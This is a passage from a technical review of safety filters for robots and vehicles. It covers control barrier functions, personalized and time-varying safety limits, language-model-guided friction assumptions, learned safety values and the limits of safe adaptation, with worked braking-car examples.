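corrections, where V₀ is the volume of the box and τ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions. For two weights between −4 and 4 and a radius of 0.1, the box has an area of 64 and the ball an area of 0.031, so K is 11. In simulated tests with a pendulum and two weights, the method needed an average of 12 corrections to reach a stricter tolerance. A method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.

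Xie and colleagues prove that when no weights in the box express the person's limit, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the box as the number of corrections grows without bound. A real program has to stop sooner, so it checks whether its last guess is close to the edge and, if so, reports that the box probably does not contain the limit. With a box that was deliberately too small, the program reported this after seven corrections.

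Fifteen people used the method to try to teach a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials on each task, with about 16 corrections per success. They also tried to teach a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, and succeeded in 84.0% of trials, with about seven corrections. The robot could still break the limit while it was learning, so users of the simulations had a reset key.

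Most failures came from mistaken corrections. The bound on K assumes that corrections are right on average, and a wrong one can permanently discard the true weights. Even successful teaching could be incomplete. The drone's targets were all above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and it never learned where the bottom edge was. It would have failed if somebody had placed a target below the gate.

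### When the user's words also shape the car's beliefs

*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user's words influence the assumptions about the road used to control a simulated car. The car has to stay in its lane on a surface of unknown slipperiness.

A slow loop runs between drives. The user types a request, such as one for a faster ride, and a large language model chooses four settings from short menus.

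| Setting | Options | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lane tolerance | 3, 5 or 10 m from the centre line | Defines the safe set |
| First estimate of friction | 0.3 (ice), 0.5 (wet) or 0.9 (dry) | Starting point of the estimator |
| Uncertainty of that estimate | 0.05 or 0.3 | A higher value lets measurements change it faster |
| Assumed measurement noise | 0.05 or 0.3 | A higher value gives each measurement less weight |

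After the drive, a language model receives the recorded data and the user's next comment, and chooses again.

A fast loop runs at every step of the drive. It calculates Ψ, the probability that the car will stay within the tolerance for the next few seconds, averaged over the friction values that the estimator considers plausible. It then allows only actions that satisfy

(expected next Ψ − present Ψ) / Δt ≥ −γ(Ψ − (1 − ε))

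Here Δt is the length of a step, 1 − ε is the target probability, and γ can be γ(q) = q. This is the condition for a control barrier function, with a probability in place of a distance. Suppose the target is 90% and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If Ψ is 95%, its expected next value must be at least 94.5%. If Ψ has dropped to 85%, the action must raise it to at least 85.5% on average.

Wang and colleagues prove that if Ψ starts above the target and every action satisfies the condition, the average of Ψ never falls below the target. They prove this by induction. If the average is q above the target at one step, averaging the condition over all possible drives shows that the average can fall by at most qΔt by the next step. The average is then still at least q(1 − Δt) above the target, which is not negative for steps shorter than one second.

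This is much weaker than a guarantee that each drive is 90% safe because good drives can offset bad ones, as with a budget on average cost. More importantly, Ψ is a probability under the system's belief about friction, which partly depends on what the user says. If the user confidently says that an icy road is dry, the car may calculate a high Ψ when its real chance of staying in the lane is low, and the theorem does not rule this out.

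How long the friction estimate stays wrong depends on the estimator's settings. Suppose the first estimate is 0.9, the true friction is 0.35, and the car takes an exact measurement every 0.2 seconds. The estimator averages the old estimate and the new measurement, giving more weight to the one with the lower assumed uncertainty.

| Uncertainty of first estimate | Assumed measurement noise | Time until the estimate falls to 0.4 |
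|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 s |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 s |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 72 s |

The language model's instructions tell it to choose the higher uncertainty when the user sounds unsure. If the road is actually wet, a driver who says it is probably dry is therefore safer than one who says it is dry.

In simulation, a user on an icy road asked first for aggressive driving and then for cautious driving. With five different language models, the car stayed within 3 m of the centre line 96–100% of the time, and its average speed fell by 5–18% after the second request. When the user wrongly said that the road was dry, the car stayed within that distance 94–100% of the time on the first drive and 100% on the second. Two other controllers kept it there between 19% and 78% of the time across these tests.

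All the results for the new method exceed 90%, but they measure the share of time the car stays within the tolerance, while the 90% target is the probability that it does so for a whole stretch of driving. A car could score 96% even if it briefly left its lane on every drive.

The friction measurements probably did more than the language model to correct the user's mistake. After the first drive, one of the models, DeepSeek-Chat, lowered its starting estimate only from 0.90 to 0.84, although the data indicated 0.35, and the car still scored 100% on the second drive.

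The theorem also applies only if the system starts out safe. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues tried 108 combinations of road conditions and settings, and in 71 of them no controller reached a safety probability of 30%.

### Should a safety limit be personal?

A safety limit becomes personal if a user can widen the lane tolerance by asking for a faster ride. Prabhakar and Billard argue that some safety limits should be personal, because whether people adopt a robot depends on how safe it feels as well as how safe it is. Nervous users will abandon a robot that seems reckless, and bolder users will abandon one that is too slow. Prabhakar and Billard propose that users label demonstrations as safe, risky or unsafe to train a filter. As users come to trust the robot more, they would relabel the demonstrations near the boundary, where they are most likely to have changed their minds. Prabhakar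 and Billard have not tested this proposal.

One objection is that trust can grow while the danger stays the same. Suppose a sensor fault makes the braking car violate its clearance once in every 1,000 approaches. After 100 approaches, a passenger has about a 90% chance of never having seen a violation. The passenger will reasonably feel safer than on the first day, but the risk has not changed for a pedestrian beside the obstacle, who is not asked for labels.

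A robot's actual safety and how safe people feel using it can improve together. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to a robot arm that people helped to steer. The filter reduced the time the arm spent violating its limits, and participants reported feeling safer. The researchers had to measure actual and perceived safety separately because neither implies the other.

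Prabhakar and Billard suggest combining the personal filter with a baseline one. This answers much of the objection, because growing trust then removes only the extra caution. The combination works well for clearances, since a car that stays 4 m away also stays 2 m away, but other personal limits can conflict with the baseline. If a passenger labels any braking above 3 m/s² as unsafe, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 16.7 m to stop. At a gap of 13 m, it could not satisfy both the passenger's limit and the 2 m clearance. The designers have to give the clearance priority, which makes the passenger's limit a strong preference rather than a hard limit.

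*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) takes a middle position. Its system learns how early and how strongly each operator should feel an intervention, while a model of the surroundings determines where the obstacles are. Two operators can therefore feel different warnings about the same wall. The braking car could similarly let passengers choose how gradually the filter brakes. This seems the better place for personal adjustment, because it can ease a passenger's nerves while any permitted value of α preserves the 2 m clearance from the pedestrian.

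### Errors in translation

Software can mistranslate a safety limit that everyone agrees on when it turns ordinary language into formal constraints. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Several loosely worded rules may become rigid conditions that exclude one another, so the planner finds no solution. Or the translation may leave out something the person took for granted, so the planner can satisfy the constraint and still do what the person wanted to prevent. Users will soon notice the first error because the robot doesn't move, but they may not notice the second until someone gets hurt.

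Checking the translation at a few points is not enough. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had language models write the function that defines the safe part of the lane, which had to be zero or more on the centre line and zero or less at both edges. One function the paper lists is exp(−|e|/e_max) − 1, where e is the distance from the centre line and e_max is the tolerance. It meets these conditions, but as printed, it is negative everywhere except on the centre line, so practically the whole lane counts as unsafe.

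*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends keeping constraints explicit and open to inspection. By that standard, the map regions of Santos and colleagues are better than a filter that takes the sentence directly, because a person looking at the map would see that "exercise station" had come to cover most of the room, while a limit stored as numbers inside a network is unreadable. Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter with sentences about a cube when the named colour belonged to a cylinder. In 64% of runs, the arm still picked up only the correctly coloured blocks. Whether it should have refused depends on what the user meant, which can't be determined from the sentence alone.

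Formal proofs cannot catch such errors, because they take the encoded limit as given. Suppose the safety engineer wants the braking car's bumper to stay 2 m from the obstacle, but the distance sensor sits half a metre behind the bumper and nobody corrects for this. The filter will keep the measured gap at 2 m or more, as proved, but the bumper may stop 1.5 m from the obstacle.

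## What happens when a safety limit is changed while the machine is running?

An engineer who finds the misplaced sensor will want to correct the limit, perhaps while the car is on the road. The minimum clearance, measured from the sensor, has to rise from 2 m to 2.5 m. At 13 m and 10 m/s, the car can meet the new limit because full braking would leave 3 m of clearance. It could also meet a 3 m limit if it brakes fully from that moment on. A limit of 5 m would come too late, because although the car is still 8 m outside that failure set, it will enter it within 1.1 seconds whatever it does.

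### Why tightening is harder than relaxing

Lowering the required clearance adds states to the car's safe set, so a car that was inside stays inside. Raising the clearance removes states, and the car stays inside only if the increase is no larger than the car's margin, which is 1 m here. At 5 m/s and the same gap, the car would need 2.5 m to stop, so the clearance could rise to 10.5 m.

Relaxing a limit can be hard to undo. Suppose the engineer lowers the clearance from 2 m to 1 m, and the controller uses the extra room to coast for 0.2 seconds. The car is then 11 m from the obstacle, still moving at 10 m/s, and can stop 1 m short of it at best, so the engineer can no longer restore the 2 m limit for this approach.

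After a limit is relaxed, the old filter still works, but it does not use the new room. Adding a constant to the barrier function enlarges the region the filter allows, but the larger region may not be safe. *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2025) gives an example. The state is a point (x₁, x₂), and b = 1 − x₁² − x₂² is a valid barrier function for a disc of radius 1, so some permitted action can always keep the point inside that disc. Just outside it, wherever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, every permitted action pushes the point further out, so a slightly larger disc is not a safe set.

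### What must hold at the moment of the switch

The basic condition for suddenly changing a safety limit is that the machine's current state lies in the new safe set, whether or not the rest of the old safe set does.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, apply this condition to robots approaching blind corners. Their filter assumes that an obstacle with a known top speed may be hiding anywhere the sensors cannot see. The robot may continue only if a prepared backup manoeuvre avoids everywhere the hidden obstacle could reach and ends in a verified safe set. Between sensor updates, the forbidden region for any given future moment never grows, so a manoeuvre that passed the check still passes. An update can change the region abruptly, and the filter must then certify the current state again, which may fail. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that meeting the safety condition for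 the current sensor snapshot does not guarantee a feasible action after the next one.

People can test some changes before making them. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, simulate a warehouse in which hazardous goods must stay 2 m from people, so a robot acquires a new limit when it picks them up. The barrier function measures spare speed:

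h = √(2A(d − D)) − closing speed

Here d is the distance, D is the required distance and A is the available braking. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robot can still stop in time. The software postpones a pickup until h is at least 0.2 m/s for every limit that the pickup would activate. For the braking car, h is 0.49 m/s with a clearance of 2 m, 0.25 m/s with 2.5 m and zero with 3 m. The sensor correction would pass the same test, but the 3 m clearance would fail because the car could only just meet it.

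Wu and colleagues prove that the system never breaks an active limit if the limits change only finitely often in any bounded period, every limit has a positive h when it takes effect, and the robots' actions always satisfy every barrier condition. Each h starts positive, and the barrier conditions keep it positive between changes. In the scenario with unfamiliar combinations of robots and goods, removing the test raised the share of runs with a violation from 40% to 96%, and robots began 217 pickups inside a forbidden region.

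A limit that takes effect when a person walks into range cannot be delayed for a test. The margin must instead come from the sensors' range, which has to exceed the sum of the required distance, the stopping distance and a small buffer. Wu and colleagues calculated that their robots needed a sensing range of at most 6.34 m and gave them 7 m.

### Changing the limit gradually

A limit that cannot change to its new value all at once may still be able to change gradually. Let b(x) be a barrier function for the strictest limit anyone will impose, and let λ(t) be the amount by which that limit is currently relaxed, between 0 and a maximum Λ. The active limit is then b(x) + λ(t) ≥ 0, and tightening it means lowering λ.

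In continuous time, the barrier condition for b is db/dt ≥ −α(b), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Outside the strict limit, b is negative, so the condition requires b to rise. Wiltz and Dimarogonas call b shiftable if some permitted action meets the condition in every state with b ≥ −Λ. Their theorem states that b(x) + λ(t) is then a valid time-varying barrier function if

dλ/dt ≥ −α_λ(λ), where α_λ(ξ) ≤ −α(−ξ) for every ξ from 0 to Λ

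The function α_λ must also be increasing, start at zero, and be convex or concave. In words, the limit must not tighten faster than the machine can retreat. Under the theorem, λ may jump up at any time but never down.

Suppose a robot that can move in any direction at up to 1 m/s must stay at least 2 m from a workbench, and this clearance is to rise to 5 m. λ then has to fall from 3 m to zero. With α_λ(λ) = λ/3, the fastest permitted schedule is λ = 3e^(−t/3). The clearance reaches 3.9 m after 3 seconds and 4.9 m after 10, but never quite reaches 5 m. With α_λ(λ) = √(λ/3), it reaches 5 m after 6 seconds. The robot could cover the 3 m in 3 seconds, so the choice of function can slow the change more than the robot's speed does. In a simplified quadcopter model, Wiltz and Dimarogonas's formula gave α a slope of 0.1, but a numerical search showed that 0.7 was also valid, which permits tightening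 seven times as fast.

The braking car's exact margin is not shiftable. Full braking keeps the margin constant but cannot increase it, so the car has to reverse to reach any clearance above 3 m. In *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025), Wiltz and Dimarogonas show how to compute a function that takes such manoeuvres into account. For each state x, a program searches through manoeuvres of up to T seconds that reach a region where the machine is known to be able to stay at least δ inside the limit. The state's value is

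H(x) = max over manoeuvres of min over t of { h(x(t)) − γt }

where h is the distance to the failure set and γ is a positive constant. The term γt lowers the value more the further ahead the worst moment lies. As the machine carries out the manoeuvre, that moment comes nearer and H rises by at least γ per second. If γ is below δ/T, this holds in every state outside the limit that the computation covers.

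Engineers can then add any constant between 0 and Λ to H without recomputing H. If H is differentiable, they can also add a changing λ(t) that obeys the rate condition. The search already respects actuator limits. The drawback is that this construction guarantees tightening only at rates below δ/T. With δ = 2 m and T = 10 seconds, that is less than 0.2 m/s, so raising a clearance from 2 m to 5 m takes more than 15 seconds.

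A person can ask for a new limit at any time, and the software can slow the change to the permitted rate. If people know the schedule of changes in advance, a planner can prepare for it. In *STL-GCS*, De Carli, Marchesini and Dimarogonas (2026) plan a route through safe sets that change over time, then use the same sets in the controller that follows the route. They tested this on a real free-flyer, a platform for space robotics.

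### When the current state fails the test

If someone asks for a clearance of 5 m while the braking car is at 13 m and moving at 10 m/s, the software can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the car does | What the actuators must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Keeps the 2 m limit | Meet the old limit |
| Delay | Keeps the 2 m limit here and applies 5 m from the next obstacle on | Meet the old limit until the change |
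| Phase in | Applies 3 m now and approaches 5 m while backing away | Increase the margin as fast as the limit tightens |
| Breach and recover | Applies 5 m now, breaks it and returns by a deadline | Complete the return in time while meeting all other limits |

Refusing or delaying the new limit keeps the old proof valid but may not protect the people the new limit was meant to protect. If the engineer asked for 5 m because a child is standing next to the obstacle, a filter that still enforces 2 m might let the car coast and use up the last metre of margin. Enforcing 3 m, which the car can still achieve, would be better.

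After stopping at 3 m, the car could reverse, accelerating at 2 m/s² for one second and then braking at the same rate for another. It would be 5 m away four seconds after the request. It would spend 2.9 seconds in total inside the new failure set and be at most 2 m too close. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is standing there, so someone with authority over the limit has to decide, preferably in advance.

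### Recovering within a proved time

An ordinary barrier condition is not enough to guarantee recovery by a deadline. If it requires dh/dt ≥ −kh, a breach may shrink by the same proportion every second without ever reaching zero. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, solve this by aiming a distance r beyond the limit. They apply the condition to h − r, which gives

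r − h(t) ≤ (r − h(0))e^(−kt)

The machine is therefore back within its limit by time t_f if r ≥ (r − h(0))e^(−k·t_f).

Suppose the workbench robot is 3 m away when the limit jumps to 5 m, so h(0) = −2 m, and it has 4 seconds to recover. With r = 0.5 m, k must be at least 0.40 per second, and the robot must start retreating at k(r − h(0)) = 1.01 m/s, just above its top speed. With r = 2 m, k can be as low as 0.17 per second, and a starting speed of 0.69 m/s is enough. Aiming further past the limit lowers the required starting speed but leaves the robot further from its work.

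The required speed here is highest at the start, so engineers need to check the actuators only for the starting state. In general, Li and colleagues require engineers to check every state the machine might pass through on the way back. In simulation, their robot reached the required region within 6 seconds from ten random starting positions without exceeding its actuator limits or hitting any of four obstacles. The theorem covers only limits that the actuators affect directly, as when a robot sets its own speed. It does not cover the braking car's clearance, because the brakes change the speed first and the gap only later. A breach of that clearance can therefore grow before it starts to shrink.

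In *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) have the designer choose a curve that rises from the present breach to zero at the deadline, and the controller keeps the safety margin h exactly on it. In one simulation, a car at 20 m/s is 20 m behind another at 15 m/s. The required gap is 1.8 seconds of travel, or 36 m, so the car is 16 m short and has 15 seconds to recover. The required gap depends on speed, so braking starts to shrink it immediately. The car must brake at 2.8 m/s² just to stop the shortfall from growing, and at 3.4 m/s² to start along a straight-line recovery. A car that could brake at only 2 m/s² could not follow any such curve.

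The method used about 25% less control effort than one earlier technique and about 65% less than another, both of which recovered before the deadline. Judged by control effort alone, early recovery is waste. That makes sense for saving energy, but when a limit protects other people, they are exposed for as long as it is breached, and this method is designed to stay in breach until the deadline. The safety engineer should therefore set the deadline, rather than whoever tunes the car for efficiency.

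### When no action satisfies every limit

A single limit can require more input than the actuators can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) describes a filter that allows a state where one limit requires an input of at least 2.6, but the actuator provides at most 2. Lowering the filter's gains reduces how fast the margins may shrink and restores a guarantee that a permitted input always exists.

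Two limits can also be impossible to meet together even when each can be met alone. With a gap of 13 m and a required clearance of 2 m, the braking car must brake at an average of at least 4.55 m/s². If a lorry is following so closely that braking harder than 4 m/s² would let it come too near, then both limits protect people but no action satisfies both.

Wu and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise whenever three robots interact under limits that apply to pairs. If two robots approach a third from opposite sides, each pair's limit relies on the middle robot being able to use all its braking for that pair. Assuming weaker brakes only postpones the problem. Even if each robot's braking is assumed to be a quarter of its real strength, a chain of six can still reach a state where they cannot avoid violating the required distance.

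When no action satisfies every limit, their filter minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls plus a small penalty for departing from the proposed action. The car with the lorry behind it would brake at about 4.3 m/s², slightly breaking both limits. The alternative is to rank the limits in advance. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) defines a controller as safe if it always keeps one group of limits in full and exceeds the others by no more than a fixed amount. This gives engineers a specific property to prove, but someone still has to decide which limits belong in which group.

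Software that silently drops a limit makes this decision without anyone noticing, much as a change to a penalty weight can. It also hides conflicts that could warn of violations. All 466 violations that Wu and colleagues recorded in four scenarios began within a second after a conflict involving one of the robots concerned, yet only 1.9–3.3% of all the robots' time steps fell within a second after a conflict. An alarm triggered by conflicts would therefore have sounded before every violation and stayed off most of the time.

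A person can't decide within a second whether to avoid a pedestrian or a lorry. The report is more useful afterwards, when the engineer can lower the permitted speed, change one of the limits or retrain the controller. Wu and colleagues trained a policy with a penalty for situations in which no action satisfied all the limits. These situations became 18–41% less frequent, but 11–65% of runs still contained a violation.

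In the meantime the machine needs a fallback. If the warehouse software receives contradictory facts about its surroundings, it keeps the last consistent set and brakes. This default is sensible for a slow robot with nothing behind it, but for the car in front of the lorry, full braking would break a limit.

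## How far does the guarantee depend on knowing the machine and its surroundings?

On a wet road, the car may brake at only 3 m/s². At 10 m/s it then needs 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 m to stop, but the obstacle is 13 m away. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 13) = 4.7 m/s, or 17 km/h. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² computes a margin of 1 m in the same state and would let the car coast for another tenth of a second before braking. The filter's proof is still correct, but only for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². The separation theorem has the same weakness, since it assumes the dynamics it is given are correct.

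### The operating domain and the price of caution

Engineers can limit the guarantee to an operating domain, such as dry roads. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) describes the domain as the conditions under which a system should operate safely by design, and warns that unexpected events or failures can take a system outside it. The car therefore has to detect when it leaves the domain. If it measured its grip only while braking hard, it would detect a wet road too late. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) adds that the domain's boundaries are uncertain, so the vehicle needs to monitor them too.

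The alternative is to include wet roads in the domain and design for the worst case. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, engineers treat model error as a disturbance, assume it stays within a bounded set, and require the safety condition to hold for every disturbance in that set. For the car, this means assuming braking of 3 m/s² at all times. At a gap of 13 m, the filter would then allow at most 8.1 m/s, down from 10.5 m/s. If the domain also includes ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the limit falls to 4.7 m/s, even on a dry summer day.

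A less cautious option is to bound the probability of a violation, which requires different knowledge. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) contrasts robust filters, which need a worst-case bound, with stochastic filters, which assume a known distribution of disturbances. It proposes a filter for cases where the distribution is uncertain. Learning the model from data still requires such assumptions. Schoellig and colleagues note, for example, that one common statistical method becomes overconfident if engineers choose the wrong form for the dynamics.

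A safety filter can become less conservative as the controller adapts. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the filter checks commands for an idealised model, and an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow that model. The filter keeps a margin for the difference between the two, and needs a smaller margin as the machine follows the model more closely.

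### Why a learned safety value is not a proof

Even on a dry road, a filter's safety proof holds only if the safety value V is correct at every step. If a neural network approximates V, a single overestimate can let the car enter a state from which it cannot stop in time.

Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation that defines V. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that the network matches the true value only if the residual is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. Standard training also penalises positive and negative residuals equally, so it doesn't make dangerous errors rarer than harmless ones.

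Their method, ConDR, trains the network towards a slightly lower value. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never exceeds the true value and is at most ετ below it, where ε is a chosen safety margin and τ is the time horizon. But the network only approximates this solution, so the proof does not cover the network.

The researchers tested the filters on two simulated aircraft, one of which steered towards the other. All runs began in states that a grid-based calculation had confirmed as safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. With standard training, 4.6% of runs ended in a collision, and with ConDR none did. When they described the same encounter with six state variables instead of three, the collision rate was 3.4% with standard training and 2.1% with ConDR.

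Checking the network at many points can bound its error over most of the domain, but not all of it. Givens and colleagues sampled 200,000 points for each of four systems. ConDR violated the conditions for a cautious value at 1–3% of them, compared with 25–52% for the standard method. From such a sample, they could say with 99.9% confidence that the error stays below a certain bound on 99% of the domain, but a controller could still spend much of its time in the other 1%.

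The margin ε also gives some protection against a wrong model. When the researchers made the pursuing aircraft faster and the other slower than the filter assumed, collision rates stayed about the same until the relative change in speed roughly equalled ε, then rose. A larger ε made the learned unsafe set less accurate. The largest ε they tried was 0.10, or 10%, whereas the wet road reduces the car's braking by 40%.

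### Adjusting the threshold while the machine runs

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts a learned filter's switching threshold, usually fixed, based on the network's recent errors. ACoFi records the network's safety value for each action, then calculates a second value one step later from the resulting state. If the first value was higher, the network overestimated the action's safety.

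ACoFi keeps a list of these overestimates and uses one of their upper percentiles, q, as a safety allowance. The controller may act only if the learned value of its proposed action exceeds

q + γε + (1 − γ)l

Here l is the present margin to the failure set, γ is the discount factor and ε is a small reserve. The percentile is 1 − α_t, and α_t changes after every step:

α_t+1 = α_t + λ(α − error)

The error is 1 if the latest overestimate was larger than q, and 0 otherwise. In the car experiments, the target error rate α was 0.2 and the learning rate λ was 0.05, so an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a step without one raises it by 0.01. If α_t starts at 0.2, ACoFi first uses the 80th percentile of past overestimates, then the 84th after one error. If α_t falls close to zero, the fallback takes over regardless of what the network predicts.

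These updates keep the long-run error rate at or below α. After T steps, the rate is at most

α + (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT)

where α₁ is the starting value of α_t. With the settings above, the limit is 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It is much weaker than a hard one because the errors may cluster when they matter most. Suppose the network makes no overestimates for 80 steps, so α_t rises to 1, and then the car reaches a wet patch where every value is too high by the same amount. ACoFi can make 20 errors in a row before its allowance is large enough to cover the overestimate. At ten decisions per second, that takes 2 seconds, as long as the car needs to stop on a dry road.

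ACoFi measures error by comparing one output of the network with another. If the network consistently overlooks an obstacle, both values may be wrong and ACoFi will record no error, even if the machine hits the obstacle. The fallback policy comes from the same network, and Huriot and colleagues do not certify it as safe.

ACoFi improved on a fixed threshold in simulation. In a Safety Gymnasium task with camera images, a car with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. With ACoFi and a target error rate of 0.1, it spent 20. It also reached fewer goals with ACoFi, 0.80 per run compared with 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter. Because the network provided the safety ratings, the step counts don't measure how often the car actually hit something.

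*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) seeks a guarantee about every step instead of an average. Its barrier filter subtracts a margin c from the predicted safety of the next state to allow for model error. The controller starts with a large c that is known to be sufficient and tests whether smaller values are enough.

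In one example, the program keeps a score for a candidate margin, starting at 1. It multiplies the score by 1.05 if the model error stays within the candidate and by 0.55 otherwise. If the error had at least a 10% chance of exceeding the candidate at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The program can therefore check after every step and accept the candidate once the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds it. Acceptance is based on past errors, so the controller uses the smaller margin only while a separate bound shows that the risk cannot have risen too far since.

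They simulated a robot in a maze, with 200 runs per method, and set a limit of 30% on the chance that the model error would exceed the margin at any step. The risk went over this limit at least once in 99.5% of runs with the updating rule that ACoFi uses, and in none with their own method. The robot took 54.4 seconds with the full margin, 51.3 with the least cautious version of their method, and 48.7 with no margin.

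A 30% limit is loose, though. With a 20% allowance for false certificates, the method's bound on the chance of ever leaving the safe set can reach 100% within five steps of the first reduction in the margin. A stricter limit would need more evidence. The method also requires engineers to know a sufficient margin at the start, so they still have to solve the worst-case problem first.

### When evidence would arrive too late

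The maze robot could gather evidence while keeping its full margin, but Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, shows that some controllers cannot gather enough evidence. The controller in this analysis must be safe under every plausible model of the machine. Its regret is the difference between its reward and that of an informed controller, which knows the true model and has to be safe only under that one.

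The analysis depends on the moment of commitment, when the controller takes the first action that would leave it unable to stay safe if a certain alternative model were true. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its brakes may deliver either 5 m/s², as on a dry road, or only 3 m/s². Once it coasts past a gap of 18.7 m, it can keep its 2 m clearance only if the road is dry, so it has committed to the dry model. Anything it learns by braking after that comes too late to justify the choice. Saligrama therefore counts only precommitment information, the evidence available before the committing action.

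The limit is easiest to calculate for a device that can overheat. In each of T rounds, the controller chooses a command u between 0 and 1. The command earns a reward of u and uses θu² of the device's thermal headroom, the heating it can still tolerate. The headroom starts at d₀ = 4 and must never fall below zero. A healthy device has θ = 0 and never heats up, while a worn one has θ = 1. After each command, a sensor shows θu plus random noise with standard deviation σ = 1.

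On a healthy device, the informed controller always chooses u = 1 and earns 1,000 in 1,000 rounds. A controller that allows for wear must keep the sum of all u² at or below d₀/θ = 4, so it earns at most 63, by choosing u = 0.063 every round. Closing the gap of 937 requires a commitment, which here is the first command that takes the sum above 4.

Each command supplies θ²u²/(2σ²) nats of evidence on average. A nat is a unit of information, and n nats correspond roughly to multiplying the odds between two models by eⁿ. Before commitment the sum of u² is at most 4, so the total evidence is at most

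I = θd₀/(2σ²) = 1 × 4/(2 × 1) = 2 nats

This multiplies the odds by about 7. Saligrama allows a violation with probability 1/T², or one in a million for 1,000 rounds. Under the theorem's simplest bound, some regret is unavoidable until the evidence reaches 2 ln T − ln 2 nats. For 1,000 rounds, that is 13.1 nats, or odds of 500,000 to 1.

The controller cannot obtain the missing 11 nats by waiting, because small commands provide little evidence and large ones use up the headroom. According to the simple bound, any controller that is safe for both devices loses at least this share of the gap on a healthy device:

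½e^(−I) − 1/T² = ½e^(−2) − 0.000001 ≈ 6.8%

That is about 63 units of reward. Over a million rounds, the controller would need 26.9 nats of information but could still collect only 2, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

The exact form of the theorem is much stricter. Let p be the probability that the controller never commits on a healthy device, and let η = 1/T². Then p must satisfy

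p ln(p/(1 − η)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/η) ≤ I

With I = 2, p is at least 0.82, so a safe controller loses at least about 82% of the gap. The 6.8% figure is a weaker bound that results from a convenient simplification.

Overcoming this limit takes a change to the machine rather than a better learning algorithm. If the device regains 0.1 units of headroom per round, the controller can collect 52 nats of evidence in 1,000 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining headroom would also help. If the controller uses commands whose squares sum to 1 and then stops, a worn device will have one unit less headroom than a healthy one. Each later reading then adds half a nat without further heating, so fewer than 30 readings provide enough evidence to commit.

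Another option is to weaken the guarantee. Saligrama notes that a budget for total violations can permit the risky exploration that a strict limit forbids. The limits on average cost in constrained Markov decision processes may therefore allow learning where a hard guarantee does not, but the people near the machine bear the risk of that exploration.

Incomplete evidence can still improve a controller's performance. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components is faulty, and the controller can inspect one per round for 36 rounds before it has to act. It then protects every component it has not ruled out. On average, it narrowed the list to 3.6 components, which raised its reward per round from 0.16 to 0.39, compared with 1 for an informed controller.

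### When safe experiments can be repeated

Saligrama also proves a positive result, using a car that repeatedly approaches a wall from the same distance. Its brakes have a fixed but unknown strength. In each approach, the controller chooses the initial speed, brakes fully and takes a noisy measurement of the deceleration. The car then returns to the start. Full braking is both the safest action and the most informative one, so the controller gains evidence with every approach without permanently reducing the safety margin.

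The controller still has to use the evidence carefully. Suppose the car has 11 m in which to stop and its brakes deliver 4 m/s², between the wet and dry values. If the controller calculates the highest safe speed from its average braking measurement, it will overestimate the brakes half the time and stop beyond the 11 m. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less likely. Over the first 101 approaches, the chance of at least one violation is about 94%.

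Subtracting a margin from the estimate solves this. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², after 100 approaches a margin of 0.07 m/s² keeps the chance of overshooting on the next approach to 1% and lowers the car's speed by less than 1%. Protecting the whole series of approaches takes a larger margin, which Saligrama calculates from a confidence bound that holds at all times simultaneously.

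The resulting controller violates the limit with probability at most 1/T² over T approaches, and its total regret grows no faster than √(T log T), so the bound on its average regret per approach is about seven times smaller after 10,000 approaches than after 100. A controller that always assumes the weakest brakes has the same regret on every approach.

This result requires the brakes and road to stay the same and the car to return to a safe starting state. If the road can freeze between two approaches, earlier measurements may be dangerously high. The result also covers only one unknown quantity, and the engineers must know that assuming a lower value for it is more cautious.

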